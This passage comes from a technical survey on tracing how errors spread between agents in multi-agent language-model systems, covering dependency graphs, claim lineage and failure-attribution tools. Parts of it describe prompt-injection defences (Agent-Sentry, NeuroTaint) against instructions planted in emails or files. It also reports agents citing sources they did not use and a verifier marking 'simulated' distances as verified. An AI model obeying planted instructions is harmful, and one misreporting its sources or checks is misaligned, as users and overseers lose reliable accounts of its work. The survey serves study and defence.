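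The typical error is matching a result to the wrong request. Suppose the Searcher requests sales figures for 2024 and then 2025, in parallel, and the 2025 result arrives first. A first-in, first-out rule would match that result to the 2024 request, and an investigator might conclude that the search tool had returned figures for the wrong year. If each result carried the identifier of its request, the investigator would not have to guess.

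Even when an output is paired with the right message, the pairing is weak evidence that the agent used the message. The Checker's answer clearly belongs with the Reader's message, but the Checker could have approved the figure without drawing on anything in the message.

### Asking agents for their sources

Agents can also cite the messages they used, and GraphTracer has a rule for such citations. But a model generates its citations in the same way as the rest of its text, so it may cite a message that had no effect on the output or leave out one that did. If asked for its sources, the Writer might well list the Searcher's report, because an original report seems like the natural thing to cite.

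*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) describes a security monitor that tries to stop agents from obeying instructions that attackers have hidden in emails, web pages or files. It asks agents for reports that are easier to check, stating where each value in a tool call came from and whether the agent copied, derived or generated it. The software removes these reports before the tool runs.

The reports form a provenance graph, whose nodes are the user's request and the tool calls. Each edge runs from the source of a value to the call that used it, and is labelled with the name of the field the value filled. Suppose a user gives an agent an account number and asks it to find the amount due in a file. The payment call then has a "recipient" edge from the user's request and an "amount" edge from the call that read the file. If the "recipient" edge came from the file-reading call instead,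 an attacker might have planted the account number in the file.

Agent-Sentry checks the agents' reports of their sources. When an agent reports copying a value, the software searches the named source's text for it. It also searches all earlier results from untrusted sources, whatever the agent reported. This can catch an agent that attributes an account number to the user when the number appears in a stranger's email. If a named source matches no recorded step, the software treats it as unknown.

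Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that the reports are not always reliable and that these checks only reduce dependence on them. On their own benchmark, the better version of Agent-Sentry blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs. Those figures measure its blocking decisions, so they don't show how many of its edges were correct.

Matching values works best when a value is long and distinctive, like an account number. It is much less reliable for ordinary claims:

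- **The same value may appear in several places.** If the Analyst and the Checker both repeat "42 million", a match can't show which of them the Writer copied it from.
- **A value may change on the way.** If the Analyst adds 10% growth and forecasts 46.2 million, the new number doesn't appear in the Reader's message.
- **A message may have an effect without supplying a value.** The word "verified" contains no figure to match, yet it influenced the Writer.

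Agent-Sentry also traces only the values in tool calls. In the market-report run, most of the damage happens in ordinary messages between agents.

ProvenanceGuard, which She and colleagues built, does a related check before a tool runs: it checks whether each value could be derived from the user's request or from earlier results. This is a good test of whether an action has support, but a value may be derivable from a message that the agent never used. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent sends Daniel $30 instead. The name and the amount both trace back to the user's request, but the agent chose the wrong tool, so ProvenanceGuard checks the tool separately.

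### Having a model read the trace

A language model can read a trace and judge which earlier content each step used. DeFA adds the resulting semantic edges to the ones it gets from matching requests and replies. Each semantic edge comes with a short explanation of what the earlier step supplied and how the later step used it, for example that a calculation took its price from a particular web page.

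It is harder to decide which output drew on which message when the trace is long. DeFA shortens very long steps and divides a long trace into segments. The model then reads one segment in detail alongside summaries of the others. It can link one step to another within that segment, and it links a step to a whole later segment if the later segment's summary suggests that the information was still in use there.

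Deng and colleagues illustrate the method with a run from Who&When. The task was to count the films that appeared in two top-ten rankings. At step 12, the WebSurfer agent retrieved a table of the domestic ranking. At step 16, the Assistant agent compared the rankings. The answer at step 19 was five films, but the correct answer was six. DeFA linked the steps as 12→16→19.

From the edge 12→16, an investigator knows which two texts to compare. The table at step 12 puts *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it, but Assistant's domestic top ten at step 16 leaves out *Demon Slayer* and includes *Wonder Woman 1984*. Assistant misread a correct table, so the error entered at step 16, the step the human annotators also chose, and step 19 only passed on the count.

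Under the full-history assumption, the first 19 steps of the run would have 171 edges, with no way to distinguish the two that matter here. Matching copied text might link steps 12 and 16 through the film titles that Assistant kept. But the mistake was an omission, and only someone who knows that Assistant was trying to reproduce the top ten of that table would notice it.

A model that reads a trace can miss a link or invent one. If DeFA's shortening dropped the tenth row of the table, the comparison would no longer expose the error. In the market-report run, a model might wrongly add s1→s5 because the Writer had the Searcher's report and both texts discuss the same sales. The explanation attached to that edge could still sound reasonable.

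Deng and colleagues accept that missing or mistaken links in the graph can affect DeFA's conclusions, especially in long runs. They found that the graph helped DeFA locate decisive errors, but they did not score the links. There is little to score them against, as Zhao found no large collection of agent runs with reliable labels for what each step relied on.

### Paraphrase and indirect influence

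Cai, Wen and Tang built NeuroTaint (*Ghost in the Agent*, 2026) to find influence that leaves few or no copied words. It searches finished runs for paths from an untrusted source, such as a web page, to a sensitive action, such as sending an email. The name comes from taint tracking, a security technique that marks untrusted data and follows it through a program.

NeuroTaint first looks for content from the source in the action, using four tests in order of cost:

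1. While the agent is running, the software adds a random code to the text from the source. If the code turns up in the action, the agent copied from that text.
2. A program measures how much of the wording the source and the action share.
3. A small language model converts both texts into lists of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program then compares the lists.
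4. The program repeats that comparison for separate passages of the source, because one sentence in a long web page has little effect on the meaning of the whole page.

The first test gives almost no false alarms, but it slightly changes the text that the agent reads and, unlike the other three, doesn't work on existing logs.

If all four tests find nothing, NeuroTaint looks for indirect influence. It replaces the source's text with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the same action. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint records a link. In the market-report run, this test might find the link s2→s4, because the Checker would probably not have written "verified" without a figure to verify.

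The answer is a prediction, since the agent doesn't run again. Removing one source at a time can also miss real influence. Suppose the Writer would have published the figure based on either the forecast or the Checker's approval alone. Removing either one leaves the other, so the output stays the same, and the test would suggest that neither message mattered.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. Half the scenarios contained a planned flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. The main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of reported flows that are real) with recall (the share of real flows that the system reports).

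| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 |

FIDES is a security system that labels data by how much the agent should trust it. It treats a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive action as strong evidence of influence, much as an investigator might assume that an agent used every message it received.

The comparison makes NeuroTaint look better than it should because FIDES was a weak baseline in this test. Half of the scenarios contained a flow, so a system that reported a flow in every scenario would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667, well above that of FIDES. FIDES raised no alarms in four of the 20 frameworks. The same researchers designed both NeuroTaint and the benchmark.

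NeuroTaint missed 13 flows. In ten, the content had become hard to recognise, mostly after repeated paraphrasing, and in the other three the influence was indirect. It also raised 16 false alarms, mostly when the action covered the same topic as the source or used facts the model could have produced without the source. Teams of agents often create these conditions because their members keep rewording one another's messages about a single topic.

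The labels record whether the researchers designed a flow into the scenario, whether or not it occurred in the run. When Claude Opus 4.6 replaced GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 0.935 to 0.547. Cai and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the stronger model, which often stopped an attack before it reached the sensitive action. Some of the apparent misses were therefore probably flows that never occurred. The test also checks only whether NeuroTaint detects a flow in each scenario, not whether it finds the right edges along the way.

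### Looking inside the model

All the methods so far work from text. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) tried to read dependencies from a model's internal activity. They used a probe, a small statistical model that learns to predict a fact from the numbers inside a larger model as that model processes text.

The researchers ran Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop and took 1,129 pairs of tool calls from 105 runs. They counted the later call as dependent on the earlier one if it contained at least four consecutive characters from the earlier call's result, which was true of 286 pairs. For example, a call that looked up orders under a customer number counted as dependent on the call that had returned that number. The probe had to predict from the model's internal activity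 at both calls whether the later one depended on the earlier one.

The probe scored 0.869, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen linked pair above a randomly chosen unlinked pair about 87% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Simpler methods did nearly as well. Predicting from the positions of the two calls alone scored 0.792, and adding tool names and text overlap raised the score to 0.830. On another benchmark, where the model planned all its calls at once, adding the model's internal activity to position did not improve the prediction.

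To find out what the probe was detecting, Sun and Kazakov changed tool results and ran the agent again. When they swapped one valid identifier for another, the predicted graph hardly changed. When they emptied a tool result, which forced the agent to change its plan, the graph changed considerably. The probe therefore seems to respond more to which calls depend on which than to the values passed between them.

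A further experiment replaced part of the model's internal activity with activity from a different run. This shifted the probe's later predictions slightly but never changed the agent's next tool call. The model's activity contains information about dependencies, but the experiment did not show that this information controls what the agent does. Llama-3.3-70B, the other model tested, gave the same result.

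The probe is also limited by its training labels, which came from copied values. Sun and Kazakov did not test links in which the agent transformed a value or acted on a message without copying anything from it. The Analyst's forecast and the Checker's "verified" are links of this kind. The study covered tool calls by a single agent and needed access to the model's internal activity, which companies that offer their models only as an online service do not usually provide.

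## Following a single claim from message to message

An arrow between two steps shows that one used the other's message, but not which part of it. Suppose the Reader's message in the market-report run contained ten facts, nine of them correct, and ten agents each used a different one. A graph of steps would link all ten agents to the message with the misread sales figure, although only one used that figure. Tracing single claims avoids this over-counting.

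### Splitting messages and matching claims

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks messages as they pass between agents and can also process old logs. A language model first splits each message into atomic claims, the smallest statements that someone could check separately. For example, "Sales were 42 million units, up 10% on last year" contains two atomic claims. A claim can be about the outside world, such as a figure or citation, or about the task, such as a constraint or decision.

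The software then compares each claim with earlier ones. It uses a natural language inference model, which judges whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

| Result | Relation to the earlier claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | Follows from it | "The company sold 4.2 million units" |
| Conflict | Contradicts it | "Sales were 42 million units" |
| New content | Neither | "The product went on sale in March" |

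Each claim becomes a node in a lineage graph, stored with its source and time. Edges record relations between claims, such as support and contradiction. A node is confirmed if its claim follows from confirmed claims or passes a check against outside evidence. Otherwise it stays unverified. An investigator can run an old message log through the same process and look for the claim where a branch of false claims began.

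Xie and colleagues designed the graph mainly to stop errors from spreading, so their software compares new claims only with confirmed ones. Nobody confirmed "42 million", so the software would treat the Checker's repetition of it as new content and miss the link to the Reader. To trace an error, an investigator also needs to compare new claims with unconfirmed ones. The arrows between steps still help, because they limit the search to messages the agent could have drawn on.

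### The worked example as a graph of claims

Assume that the Analyst expected growth of 10%. The market-report run then contains these claims:

| Claim | First appears at | Relation to earlier claims |
|---|---|---|
| a: Sales were 4.2 million | s1, in the search result | New |
| b: Sales were 42 million | s2 | Conflicts with a |
| c: Sales will reach 46.2 million | s3 | Calculated from b and the growth rate |
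| d: The figure in b is verified | s4 | Refers to b and adds no evidence |
| e: Two independent sources support b | s5 | Relies on c and d |

As in the graph of steps, the Writer's two sources, c and d, both lead back to the Reader. The claims also show that the forecast cannot support the sales figure, because the Analyst calculated the forecast from that figure. They also show that b conflicts with the only document any agent retrieved.

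He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, give a general test for such cases, as part of a design for agents with long-term memory. Let Roots(*x*) be the set of accepted original sources that one reaches by following the links back from claim *x*. Claims *u* and *v* are independent only if

Roots(*u*) ≠ ∅, Roots(*v*) ≠ ∅ and Roots(*u*) ∩ Roots(*v*) = ∅.

In words, each claim must have at least one source, and the claims must share none. The forecast and the verification both lead back to the sales report, so they fail this test. Scholars of hadith, the sayings attributed to the Prophet Muhammad, applied a similar rule centuries ago. They attached the full chain of transmitters to each saying, graded the chain by its weakest member, and let only independent chains strengthen one another (Raja, 2026, *Grading the Narrators*).

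Even if the Checker had opened the report, its check would have failed He and Yu's strict test because it would still have shared a source with the forecast. Yet a second reading could have exposed the misread figure, though not a mistake in the report itself. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) shows mathematically that repeated readings of one document add information only up to a limit, which is lower when the readers tend to make the same mistakes. In the paper's experiments with a language model, the errors of repeated readings had a correlation of about 0.72.

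The Writer could not have settled the matter by studying the two messages more closely. Bara proves that one cannot in general tell copies from independent confirmation by the text of the reports. In one experiment, a method that treated reports as independent became far too confident as the number of reports drawn from a single source rose from 1 to 32. The share of its estimated ranges that contained the true value fell from 94% to 26%. Grouping reports by similarity didn't solve the problem, because the groups depended mostly on how the reports presented the evidence and hardly at all on the number of sources.

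Telling the Writer that its sources share an origin might not be enough either. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested language models as judges of news claims and added a note that all the reports were reprints of one story. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the note into account, but two smaller models, phi4 and Llama 3.2, did not. Having software count the sources in the graph is probably safer than leaving the counting to the agent.

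### How much provenance survives each hand-off

A claim is easier to trace if it carries its own history. Cao and Dou tested this in November 2026 in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, using claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia. They chose claims that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts, and passed each one through five agents in a row. Each agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, although, like the Checker, it had no new evidence to check the claim against.

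In the baseline, an agent received only the previous agent's text. In the other condition, it received a record containing the claim, its support status, its source, the evidence and its transmission history, and had to return an updated record. Five chains each used a single small open-weight model, and a sixth used all five models in a fixed order. Each claim went through every chain three times with different random seeds.

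The provenance preservation rate is the share of outputs at one stage that pass all of these checks:

1. The output is valid JSON, a format for structured data, and its claim field isn't empty.
2. The support status matches the one the agent received.
3. The source matches the one the agent received.
4. The evidence is intact.
5. The transmission history and the number of hand-offs fit the current stage.

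| Stage | Same model throughout (all five models) | Mixed chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.51% | 100.00% (Qwen) |
| 2 | 84.32% | 100.00% (Gemma) |
| 3 | 91.92% | 99.67% (Llama) |
| 4 | 93.57% | 64.60% (Mistral) |
| 5 | 91.45% | 99.93% (Granite) |

The mixed chain seems to recover at stage 5 because each check compares an agent's output with the information supplied at that stage. The table therefore doesn't show how many claims kept their provenance through the whole chain, and Cao and Dou don't report that number.

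If every stage covered the same claims, the pass rates at each stage limit the share of claims that could have passed at all five. That share cannot exceed the lowest of those rates. It also cannot fall below 100% minus the sum of the failure rates, which is the result if no claim failed at more than one stage. These limits give a range of 64.2% to 64.6% for the mixed chain and 51.8% to 84.3% for the same-model chains.

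Cao and Dou also tested whether the claims kept their meaning, by running the inference model in both directions. If the original and the output each follow from the other, they are equivalent. If only the original follows from the output, the agent has added something, as in "42 million units, a company record". If only the output follows from the original, the agent has left something out. After five stages, 62.67% of the same-model outputs were equivalent to the original without the record and 96.95% with it. In the mixed chain, 31.33% were equivalent without the record and 95.73% with it.

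It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the provenance information. An agent that has to fill in a claim field may copy the claim, whereas an agent writing a summary is likely to reword it. The checks also do not test whether the evidence supports the claim. If the Checker had wrongly set the status of "42 million" to "supported", later agents could have copied that status and scored 100%.

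### Repeating an error without adopting it

Suppose the Editor had written, "The Checker calls 42 million verified, but the report gives 4.2 million." This sentence repeats the wrong figure to correct it. If the splitting step reduced it to two bare claims about sales, the Editor would appear to have accepted the wrong figure. Xie and colleagues therefore count a false claim as adopted only if an agent commits to it or relies on it in its output, and exclude explicit rejections.

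*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) shows how much it can matter to distinguish an agent's own hallucinations from the teammate errors it reports. The June 2026 version reported that hallucinations rose from 0.492 to 0.658 when agents received all of their teammates' outputs. Rodrigues had not kept the outputs from those runs, so re-scored a later set in October and withdrew the original conclusion.

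In the later runs, a planner, a booking agent and an advisor prepared a trip for two travellers. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong city and airport and told it to include them in every update. The advisor had weather for the wrong month, and the planner's notes covered only part of the trip. The agents either exchanged no messages or received everything their teammates wrote. The original judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared each output with six facts: the destination, airport, dates, budget, weather and trip length. It flagged every fact that the output contradicted, even if the agent was quoting a teammate.

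For the re-scoring, three models from different companies labelled each fact in each output as wrong and asserted, wrong but attributed to another source, correct, or absent, and the majority label counted. The scores below are the average share of the six facts, for agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5.

| What counts as an error | No messages | All outputs shared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any contradiction, original judge | 0.289 | 0.554 | +0.265 |
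| Any wrong value, new judges | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |
| Wrong value attributed to another source | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| Wrong value asserted as the agent's own | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |

The new judges largely reproduced the original increase when they counted every wrong value, but found no increase when they counted only assertions. The small fall in assertions could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.046 to +0.004). Of the 50 outputs that the planner and advisor wrote after seeing the booking agent's messages, 49 attributed the wrong city to another source and one gave the right city. A lineage graph that matched only wording would have shown both agents adopting the error.

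This result calls for caution because only 10 trials had shared outputs, no human has yet checked the labels, and the instructions told agents to point out discrepancies. In November, Rodrigues ran 40 new trials per condition with Claude models as judges. Sharing lowered the assertion rate by 0.051 if two judges had to agree that a value was asserted, but raised it by 0.016 if one judge was enough. With the newer Claude Opus 5.5 as the agents and 16 trials per condition, sharing lowered the assertion rate from 0.156 to 0.018 according to one judge, while attributed errors became more common.

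Agents do adopt false claims in other settings. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave five agents partial views of where an object had moved and had one agent lie in half of the runs. They counted references to a statement separately from endorsements of it, and agents adopted the false statement more readily than its truthful counterpart. A majority of the other agents found the right location in 72.5% of honest runs but only 14.2% of runs with a liar. The results probably differ from those of the travel study partly because the travel agents could compare the wrong city with their task description, while no agent in this experiment had seen all the moves. Each repeated claim in a lineage graph therefore needs a label for whether the agent asserts, reports or rejects it.

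### Where claims are hard to follow

Splitting a message into claims often works well, but it can go wrong. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) describes a manual check of 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 responses. All but one were faithful to the response, and three claims were missing. Thirteen of the extracted claims made no sense without their context, which is a particular problem for a one-word message like "verified".

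Results were worse in *MedRAGChecker* (2026), where a smaller model extracted claims from biomedical answers. Of 50 sets of claims, 12 contained claims split too finely and 8 contained several facts merged into one claim. Merging brings back the original problem that one wrong fact makes the whole claim look wrong. In 6% of cases the model invented a claim, which would leave an investigator tracing an error that no agent had made.

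Paraphrase makes matching harder. When *CREDENCE* (2026) compared extracted claims with reference answers, scores based on meaning were 15 to 44 percentage points higher than scores based on shared words, which gave no credit for many paraphrases. Matching by meaning also produces errors, as Xie and colleagues found when they tested several methods on claims taken mostly from real agent logs. Their default inference model was right 71.2% of the time and wrongly accepted 2.3% of the claims that were not restatements. GPT-4o-mini was right 78.8% of the time but wrongly accepted 20.5% of those claims, and each such mistake could link a claim to an earlier one it did not come from. These percentages are only rough, because they are consistent with a test set of as few as 52 claims.

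A small change in wording can also greatly change what a claim means. "Sales were 4.2 million" and "sales were 42 million" are nearly identical as text, so a comparison based on similarity scores might count the Reader's mistake as a restatement of the report. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler change, in which a condition that agents must meet before acting is still mentioned after the hand-off, but only as a caveat that the next agent can set aside.

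Aggregation combines several claims into one. To trace the forecast of 46.2 million, an investigator has to recognise that it was calculated from the sales figure and the growth rate, and link it to both. Tracing it would have been harder still if the Writer had turned the forecast into "demand is strong". In their survey of provenance research, Wang and colleagues list tracing claims through paraphrase, summary and aggregation over long runs as an unsolved problem.

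### Errors of omission

An omission leaves no false claim to follow. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) finds that summaries one agent writes for another tend to keep facts but drop the rules on how to use them. An agent might learn a customer's diagnosis but not that it must keep the diagnosis confidential. Every claim in the summary is true, and the receiving agent can't tell that anything is missing. Omissions are common, accounting for 29.1% of 824 annotated errors at hand-offs between agents in *AgentAsk* (2025).

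An investigator can look for omissions by matching claims from an agent's input to its output. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) did this for chains of two or three agents that revised one another's answers. They paired each claim with the closest one in the next agent's answer and classed the 11.4% of claims that had no match as deleted. Deleting claims can make a chain look more reliable than it is. In the three-agent chains, the hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

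Most deletions are harmless, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. The investigator has to work out which missing claims a later agent needed. Language models have been poor at noticing gaps. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify text removed from a document. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), models given both versions scored 86.2% to 99.5% at finding insertions, but 56.9% lower on average at finding omissions. Newer models may do better. Marking the gaps with placeholders helped considerably, so agent software that shortens messages should mark its cuts. In tests on clinical notes, checking for each expected fact separately also exposed an omission that a single overall judgement had missed.

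Forward matching would not explain the Checker's failure to open the sales report. The report was never in the Checker's input, so no claim disappeared between its input and its output. An investigator can find that omission only by comparing what the Checker did with what its role required.

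## Tracing back from a failure to its origin

With a graph of steps or claims, an investigator can search backwards from a failure. The search starts at the symptom, follows each incoming arrow to the step it came from, and repeats this until it reaches no new steps. It collects the symptom's ancestors. For a symptom *f*,

Ancestors(*f*) = {*v* : a path of arrows leads from *v* to *f*}.

The investigator then ranks or labels the ancestors to decide where the error entered.

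In the market-report run, the search starts at the Editor's step, s6, and moves back through s5, then s3 and s4, then s2, and finally s1. All five earlier steps are ancestors of s6, so the search alone doesn't rule any of them out. Picking the earliest ancestor would wrongly blame the Searcher, just as it would wrongly blame step 12 in the film-ranking run that Deng and colleagues traced.

Picking the latest step is a common mistake too. When *AgentTrace* (2026) asked a language model for the earliest step that led to an error, 82 of the model's 173 wrong answers named the step where the error appeared.

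The backward search rules out side branches. If a seventh agent had translated the Reader's message and nobody had used the translation, no path would lead from the translation to s6. This works only if the graph leaves out links that carried nothing. *HADES* (2024) describes what goes wrong otherwise in security investigations, which trace attacks through records of programs and files. If an investigator treats every input to a long-running program as a cause of all its later outputs, the number of apparent causes grows out of control, which investigators call dependency explosion. An orchestrator that reads every message in a run creates the same problem, since everything it has read becomes an ancestor of everything it writes afterwards.

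*Minos* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) therefore adds a second condition when tracing a cyberattack back from an alert. An event is included only if it is both an ancestor of the alert and relevant to the attack. A single computer can log terabytes a day, and less than 0.001% of the events may belong to an attack. A language model guesses what the attacker did earlier and searches for evidence of it. For each event found, one model argues that it was malicious, another argues that it was harmless, and a third decides. Across 14 attacks, the system recovered 92% of the relevant material on average, and 64% of what it reported was relevant. Tracing an agent's error requires a similar judgement about content.

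### How far back the origin lies

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and measured the distance from an error's origin to its symptom. In the 88 runs from Who&When, the median distance was 5.5 steps and the longest was 126. The distance varied with how the error began.

| How the error began | Runs | Median distance in steps |
|---|---|---|
| An agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information | 35 | 6 |
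| An agent asserted something it had not observed | 25 | 5 |
| An agent misread or dropped an observation | 10 | 8.5 |

The Reader's mistake is of the last kind. Wang and colleagues report that other agents usually accept and repeat a fabricated fact within a few turns, while a misread observation tends to travel further before it surfaces. This comparison rests on only ten misread observations, and the type of system may explain part of the difference. Fabrications started 39% of the failures in the CaptainAgent teams but 7% of those in Magentic-One, whose runs are much longer. The median distance an error travelled before surfacing was 5 steps in CaptainAgent and 18 in Magentic-One.

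The errors passed through a median of five recorded links before reaching the symptom, and a backward search has to get each link right. If 90% of the links in a graph were correct and mistakes were independent, a chain of five would be fully correct only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

In many runs, the failure also had more than one origin. In 26 of the 95, a second, independent error by the agents contributed to the failure, and in another eight the second problem was in the surrounding software. An investigator who stops at the first origin in such a run leaves the other in place.

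Other studies have also found long distances. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs of single coding agents. A language model drafted the labels, and two people checked and finalised them. The median run had 27 steps. Half of the runs had gone decisively wrong by step 7, but the median first visible sign came at about step 16. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs with human labels. The labelled error came a median of 48 steps before the end, and in 28.4% of the runs more than 100 steps followed it. *LongRCA Bench* measures these distances to the end of the log, which may come well after the first visible sign.

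One of the coding runs shows why a mistake is hard to trace when its first symptom appears many steps later. At step 2, the agent tried to move into a project's folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built a whole website in the wrong place, and the first error message appeared at step 23. The agent's working folder linked the two steps, not any message, so an investigator could connect them only if the log recorded that folder.

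The evidence that agents overlook can help the investigator. In 32 of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, evidence against the error was already there when the error entered. They also recorded how agents came to leave such evidence unused, whenever it appeared:

- In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it.
- In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms in question as verified.

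A step that contradicts its own input, as the Reader's does, is a good candidate for the origin.

Agents' attempts to fix an error can make its origin harder to find. They responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. The same error can therefore reappear later in the log and look like a new mistake.

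### Ranking the ancestors with GraphTracer

Zhang and colleagues built GraphTracer for agents that search for information over many turns. The software gives each output an identifier, prompts agents to cite the earlier outputs they are using, and draws an arrow for each citation. To trace a failure, it first ranks ancestors by their position in the resulting graph.

An output becomes a node only if a later step cites it. About half of the steps become nodes, with about 2.5 arrows each. A 30-step run would have roughly 15 nodes and 37 arrows, compared with 435 under the full-history assumption. Taken literally, the rule would also exclude the final answer, because no later step cites it, so the search has to add it as a starting point.

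To rank the ancestors, GraphTracer gives each one an impact score:

Impact(*v*) = α × out(*v*) + (1 − α) × paths(*v*).

Here out(*v*) is the number of arrows leaving step *v*, and paths(*v*) is the number of paths through *v* that lead from a source (a step with no incoming arrows) to the symptom. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and the paper gives no value for it.

The market-report run has one source, s1, and two paths to the symptom, s1→s2→s3→s5→s6 and s1→s2→s4→s5→s6. In the table, α = 0.5 and a path counts only toward the steps between its endpoints.

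| Step | Arrows out | Paths through | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, Searcher | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| s2, Reader | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| s3, Analyst | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s4, Checker | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s5, Writer | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

The Reader correctly ranks first. Now suppose three more agents read the Writer's draft and write a headline, a summary and a chart caption, and the Editor works only from their texts. Each of the two paths splits into three, making six. The Writer's score rises to 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.5, and the Reader's to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4. The Writer now ranks first, although the error still began with the Reader.

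Changing α would not make the Reader rank first again. All six paths pass through both steps, so their second terms are equal. The Writer has more outgoing arrows, so it ranks higher for any α above 0, and the two steps tie at α = 0.

The score measures how widely a step's output spread, not whether the step introduced the error. It can also be low for an origin that is a source. If the sales report had been wrong, the origin would have been s1, which has the lowest score in the table. Counting the ends of each path would raise s1's score only to 1.5.

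GraphTracer also marks an arrow when the outputs at its two ends contradict each other. This signal would work better in this example because it would single out s1→s2, the link where the error entered. The impact score does not use these marks and only sets the order in which GraphTracer examines the ancestors. GraphTracer then simulates a correction at each candidate to see whether the failure would disappear.

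### Training on injected faults

Zhang and colleagues used this procedure to label failed runs, and then trained a small language model to find the origin and the path of an error by itself. Because labelled failures are scarce, they also made new ones from successful runs. They damaged each run in one of three ways, reran the affected part, and kept the result if it failed:

- They corrupted a source that many later steps used, to imitate a search that returns outdated data.
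- They changed one of two outputs that fed the same later step, so that the two contradicted each other.
- They removed an arrow that lay on many paths.

Injecting faults gives reliable labels with little effort, because the researchers know where they put each fault. The full dataset has 2,147 cases. But injected faults may differ from natural ones. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, only one error began in the outside environment, while 42% began with a wrong decision and 26% with a fabrication. A model trained on many corrupted sources might attribute failures to sources too often.

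During training, half of the reward depended on naming the right origin and half on giving the right path. The reward for the path was e^(−*d*), where *d* is the number of steps one must add or delete to turn the model's path into the labelled one. Suppose the label for the market-report run is s2→s3→s5→s6 and the model answers s2→s4→s5→s6. Matching the label takes one deletion and one addition, so *d* = 2 and the total reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × e^(−2), or about 0.57 instead of 1. But the error took both paths, and the one through the Checker better explains why the Writer trusted the figure. Training on a single path per failure teaches a model to leave out such explanations.

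Zhang and colleagues tested the finished model, GraphTracer-8B, on cases they had held back from training. They ran each test with and without the correct answer to the agents' task.

| Task | Source accuracy, with answer | Source accuracy, without | Path accuracy, with answer | Path accuracy, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 76.4% | 58.3% | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Mathematics | 62.2% | 43.9% | 60.8% | 41.3% |
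| Agent tasks | 56.5% | 39.8% | 38.7% | 26.2% |

Source accuracy is the share of cases in which the model identified the right origin. Path accuracy is meant to measure whether it traced the error's whole route, but the paper's results also label these two columns "agent" and "step", so a correct path may only mean a correct step.

Source accuracy fell by 17 to 18 percentage points when the correct answer was not provided. This matters because people often use agents for questions whose answers they don't know. With the answer, two much larger models found the source more accurately than GraphTracer, Gemini 2.5 Pro on mathematics (63.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4 on agent tasks (58.9%). Without it, GraphTracer led on every measure. The test had only 215 cases across the three kinds of task, so a difference of one or two points could come from a single case. The test cases also came from the same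 process as GraphTracer's training data, which gave it an advantage over models that had never seen such data.

GraphTracer's step accuracy on Who&When, without the correct answers, was 28.0% for the hand-crafted logs and 44.4% for the algorithm-generated ones. Chen and colleagues could not reproduce these published results.

### Labelling the error forwards with EMFA

Liao and colleagues call their method EMFA, short for error-propagation modeling for failure attribution. It searches backwards through the graph and then reads the steps it has found in the order they happened:

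1. From the question alone, it works out what a successful answer would need. It then looks through the last five steps for the latest one that answers the question, and treats that as the symptom. If the run reached its length limit without an answer, it uses the last step.
2. A language model divides the log into subtasks and draws an arrow wherever one step uses information from another, with a note of what passed between them.
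3. The software follows the arrows back from the symptom and keeps every step it reaches.
4. A language model goes through those steps from first to last, and labels where a deviation is introduced, propagated, transformed or corrected.
5. EMFA picks up to two candidates from the labelled steps and up to two from any loops in the run.
6. A language model judges whether repairing each candidate would have saved the run.

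The labelling has to run forwards because the same output can be a new mistake or an inherited one, depending on what the agent received. In the market-report run, s1 is clean and s2 introduces the error. The Analyst transforms it into a forecast, the Checker and the Writer propagate it, and it becomes visible at s6. The two-way search leaves s2 as the obvious candidate, whereas the backward search alone left five.

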